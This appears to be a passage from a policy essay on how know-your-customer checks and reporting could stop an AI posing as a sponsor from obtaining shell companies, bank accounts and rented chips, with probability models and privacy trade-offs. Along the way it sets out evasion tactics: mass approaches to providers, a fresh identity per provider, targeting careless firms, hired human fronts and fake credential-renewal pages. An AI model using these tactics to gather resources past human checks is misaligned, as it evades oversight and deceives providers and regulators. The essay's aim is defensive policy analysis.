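More firms refused business in the second round, but fewer of the rest asked for proper documents. The two rounds covered different lists of firms, so the comparison is tentative.

Findley and colleagues suggest that the new laws may have changed so little partly because public registers of beneficial owners, the main reform of the decade, did not at the time verify what owners declared. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Requiring only a declaration may therefore do much less than requiring proof. Britain now requires proof from directors and owners, so repeating the experiment there would be a good test of whether verification works better.

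### The weakest-link calculation

Even a small number of careless firms can undo everyone else's care, because a sponsor needs only one. Let *q* be the share of providers that skip the check. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one provider in ten skips the check, an AI that tries 20 providers has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. If a reform cuts the share to one in a hundred, the chance falls to 18%, but the AI can raise it to 87% by writing to 200 providers. The reform would therefore have little effect, because an AI can send the extra emails in minutes.

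The 10% in the second round of the experiment is a measured value for *q*, at least for shell companies in 2020–21. At that rate, 7 emails would give slightly better than even odds, and 22 would give a 90% chance.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs the sponsor nothing. Suppose instead that each refusal has a probability *r* of leading to a report that ends the whole attempt. At each approach, the sponsor succeeds with probability *q*, loses everything with probability (1 − *q*)*r*, and otherwise moves on to the next provider. If it can keep going indefinitely, the chance that success comes before a fatal report is:

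*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

| Providers that skip the check | No reports | 1% of refusals end the attempt | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

With *q* at 1% and *r* at 5%, the sponsor's overall chance of success is 17%, however many providers it is willing to approach. The attempt ends after about 17 emails on average. The odds are even when the chance of a fatal report at each approach equals the chance of success, so the less careful providers are, the more reporting is needed to protect the industry.

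In the experiment, about 62% of the emails got no reply, and a firm that never read an email can't report it. Only about 29% met a refusal or a request for documents. To cut the sponsor's chance to 50% when *q* is 10%, about a third of the firms that sent those responses would have to make a report that ended the attempt. The real share is probably far lower, because a firm that asks for a passport and never hears back has little reason to report anyone. If only outright refusals led to reports, 69% of the firms that refused would have to make such a report.

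Some assumptions behind these figures favour the defenders. In the model, the sponsor picks providers at random, but a sponsor that had learned which firms were careless could go straight to one of them. In the model, a report about one name also stops attempts under every other name, but an AI could write to each provider as a different person and would then lose only one email account when reported.

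A report therefore needs to contain something that the sponsor can't easily replace. An AI can make up a new name at will, but it would have more trouble replacing a bank account, a verified director or the face of a hired front. This is a reason to combine identity rules with reporting. If every attempt requires a real passport, each report deprives the AI of a person it had to find, brief and pay, and gives the police somebody to question.

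Other assumptions favour the AI, such as that it needs only one of a company, a bank account and rented computers. It may need all three. If it makes 20 attempts at each with a *q* of 10%, its chance of getting all three is about 68%. At a *q* of 1%, the chance is 0.6%. These figures treat the three checks as independent, but one hired front with a clean record could pass all of them.

The calculation also leaves out where reports go. A bank may report to a government unit that never tells the company registrar, and the researcher may report to a platform that closes one account. One way to raise *r* would be to give all of them the same place to send reports and tell them to include the payer's account and the exact wording of the offer. That could help even if the share of careless providers stayed the same, and most customers would not have to do anything extra.

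### Privacy, exclusion and power

A system in which one report led every provider to refuse a customer would be hard on the few customers reported by mistake. Suppose a refugee with an expired passport raises money for scientists, and each provider he approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him. After ten approaches, he has a 40% chance of having been reported at least once, and the system would then shut him out for having the wrong papers. He would need the right to see and contest the report, but a false sponsor could use the same right to learn how it had been caught.

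Identity requirements exclude some people even when the checks work correctly. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Porcelli's design excludes residents of non-EU countries and anyone without a suitable device. A researcher who refused every sponsor without a credential would lose honest donors in much of the world, and an AI with $13 might still pass the check.

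Personhood credentials protect privacy better than the usual alternative of sending a passport to every website. But in the wallet design, the issuer still sees when a person collects new tokens, so a state that ran the issuer would know who had tokens, though not which websites they visited. People may also hold back from criticising a government if they suspect a hidden flaw in the privacy protections. And once people are used to proving their personhood, a false sponsor could ask the researcher to "renew her credential" on a fake page and collect her passport details.

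Agent identifiers raise the same conflict. A register that named every agent's owner would help the researcher trace the foundation's assistant, but it would also expose a journalist who used an agent to look into a company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that accountability doesn't always require this exposure. It describes a split-knowledge design within China's national system for agent identity. Split knowledge generally means that no single party holds enough information to link an agent to its owner. The owner's protection then depends on the parties refusing to pool what they know, which is hard to count on if one government can give orders to all of them.

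Whoever issues the proof gains power over the people who need it. A government that revokes someone's identity record can stop that person from getting new tokens, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss their writing as the work of bots. Private issuers can also concentrate power and personal data. According to research cited by Porcelli, in the American states that require age checks, one company serves over 60% of the websites that verify their visitors, and it often collects face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site. Having several issuers spreads this power but gives a false sponsor more chances to find a careless one.

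Governments could limit these burdens by requiring strong proof of identity only where a deception would do the most harm. Few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at once, so a company that supplies them could meet each one. This rule would hardly affect the refugee or the shy donor. It also wouldn't apply to the foundation, because a sponsor offering $2,000 for a literature review would fall far below any sensible threshold.
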